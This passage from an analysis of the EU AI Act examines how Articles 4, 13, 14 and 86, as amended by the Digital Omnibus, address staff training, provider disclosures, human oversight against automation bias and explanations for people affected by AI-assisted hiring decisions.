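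The old wording set a goal without defining it, and researchers have not found a literacy test score above which people stop accepting wrong advice. The change therefore removed a standard that would have been hard to apply. But a company can now meet the duty with a general course, the type of training that has done least to improve decisions. Article 4 does require companies to consider the context in which staff will use the system. To do this, a company could teach recruiters where its software fails and have them practise finding those mistakes. According to Mondaq, Article 26(2) sets more specific competence and training requirements for deployers of high-risk systems, but the Omnibus postponed these too.

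Article 13 covers what the provider tells the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to the article's wording. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that may affect it. "When appropriate", they must also state how the system performs for specific groups of people. This part has the best experimental support, since such descriptions have led to more appropriate reliance.

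However, the experiments gave these descriptions to the people making the decisions, while Article 13 requires the provider to give them to the company, so a recruiter using the system may never see them. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but the article does not require an explanation of every recommendation. A stricter requirement would have had weak support, because explanations have improved decisions little on average.

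### Oversight and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness alone protects people only weakly, as it did the students in Skitka's flight simulation. Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong recommendations overseers may accept and does not explicitly require anyone to count them. Romeo and Conti, citing Ruschemeier and Hondrich, argue that the Act does not adequately address automation bias in decisions people and AI make together. They wrote before the Omnibus, but Osborne Clarke's copy shows that the wording of Article 14 has not changed.

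The article leaves room for better protection. It allows oversight measures that the provider builds into the system, which could include a forcing function, and a deployment test would show whether it works. The right to overrule the system is of little use if a recruiter has 30 seconds for each CV, or has to justify her decision to her manager only when she disagrees with the system.

When software identifies someone at a distance, for example from a camera image of their face, the Act bars anyone from acting on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each person accepts 30 per cent of wrong matches. If their mistakes are independent, 9 per cent of wrong matches will get past both, but if the same misleading similarities fool them both,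 the figure stays at 30 per cent. The second check therefore adds more protection if the second person doesn't know what the first decided and can consult other evidence.

### Explanations for people affected by a decision

Articles 13 and 14 serve the people who use a system, while Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to people affected by decisions made with it. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the systems that are high-risk because of their use. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

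It is unclear when people can start to use this right. Article 86 seems to have applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, because it is outside the third chapter, where the Omnibus postponed three sections. But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. The exemption for older systems also appears to cover the whole Act except its bans on certain practices. Read literally, it would shield the users of every high-risk system now on the market until that system's design changes significantly after the new dates.

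A recruiter needs an explanation that helps her judge, before she decides, whether the AI's recommendation is likely to be wrong. A rejected applicant needs to know afterwards what happened, so that she can correct an error, challenge the decision or apply again with a better chance. She learns little about the AI's role from a chart showing that two years out of work lowered her score by 20 points. She also needs to know whether the recruiter read her CV before seeing the score, and whether the recruiter was free to overrule it.

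Most of the experiments on explanations tested people who make decisions, so they can't show whether Article 86 will help the people affected by them. A suitable experiment would give participants decisions on job applications, some of which contain a mistake, and randomly vary the explanation. A good explanation would lead more of the wrongly rejected participants to find the mistake and challenge the decision, without leading many more of the rightly rejected to challenge theirs. Satisfaction would be a poor measure, because an applicant who finds a wrong decision reasonable after reading the explanation has less reason to challenge it, and the employer may never learn of the mistake.

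The two kinds of explanation don't have to appear on the same screen. If a deployment test shows that a chart makes recruiters accept more wrong scores, the employer can hide the chart until the recruiters have decided and still use it when responding to an applicant.
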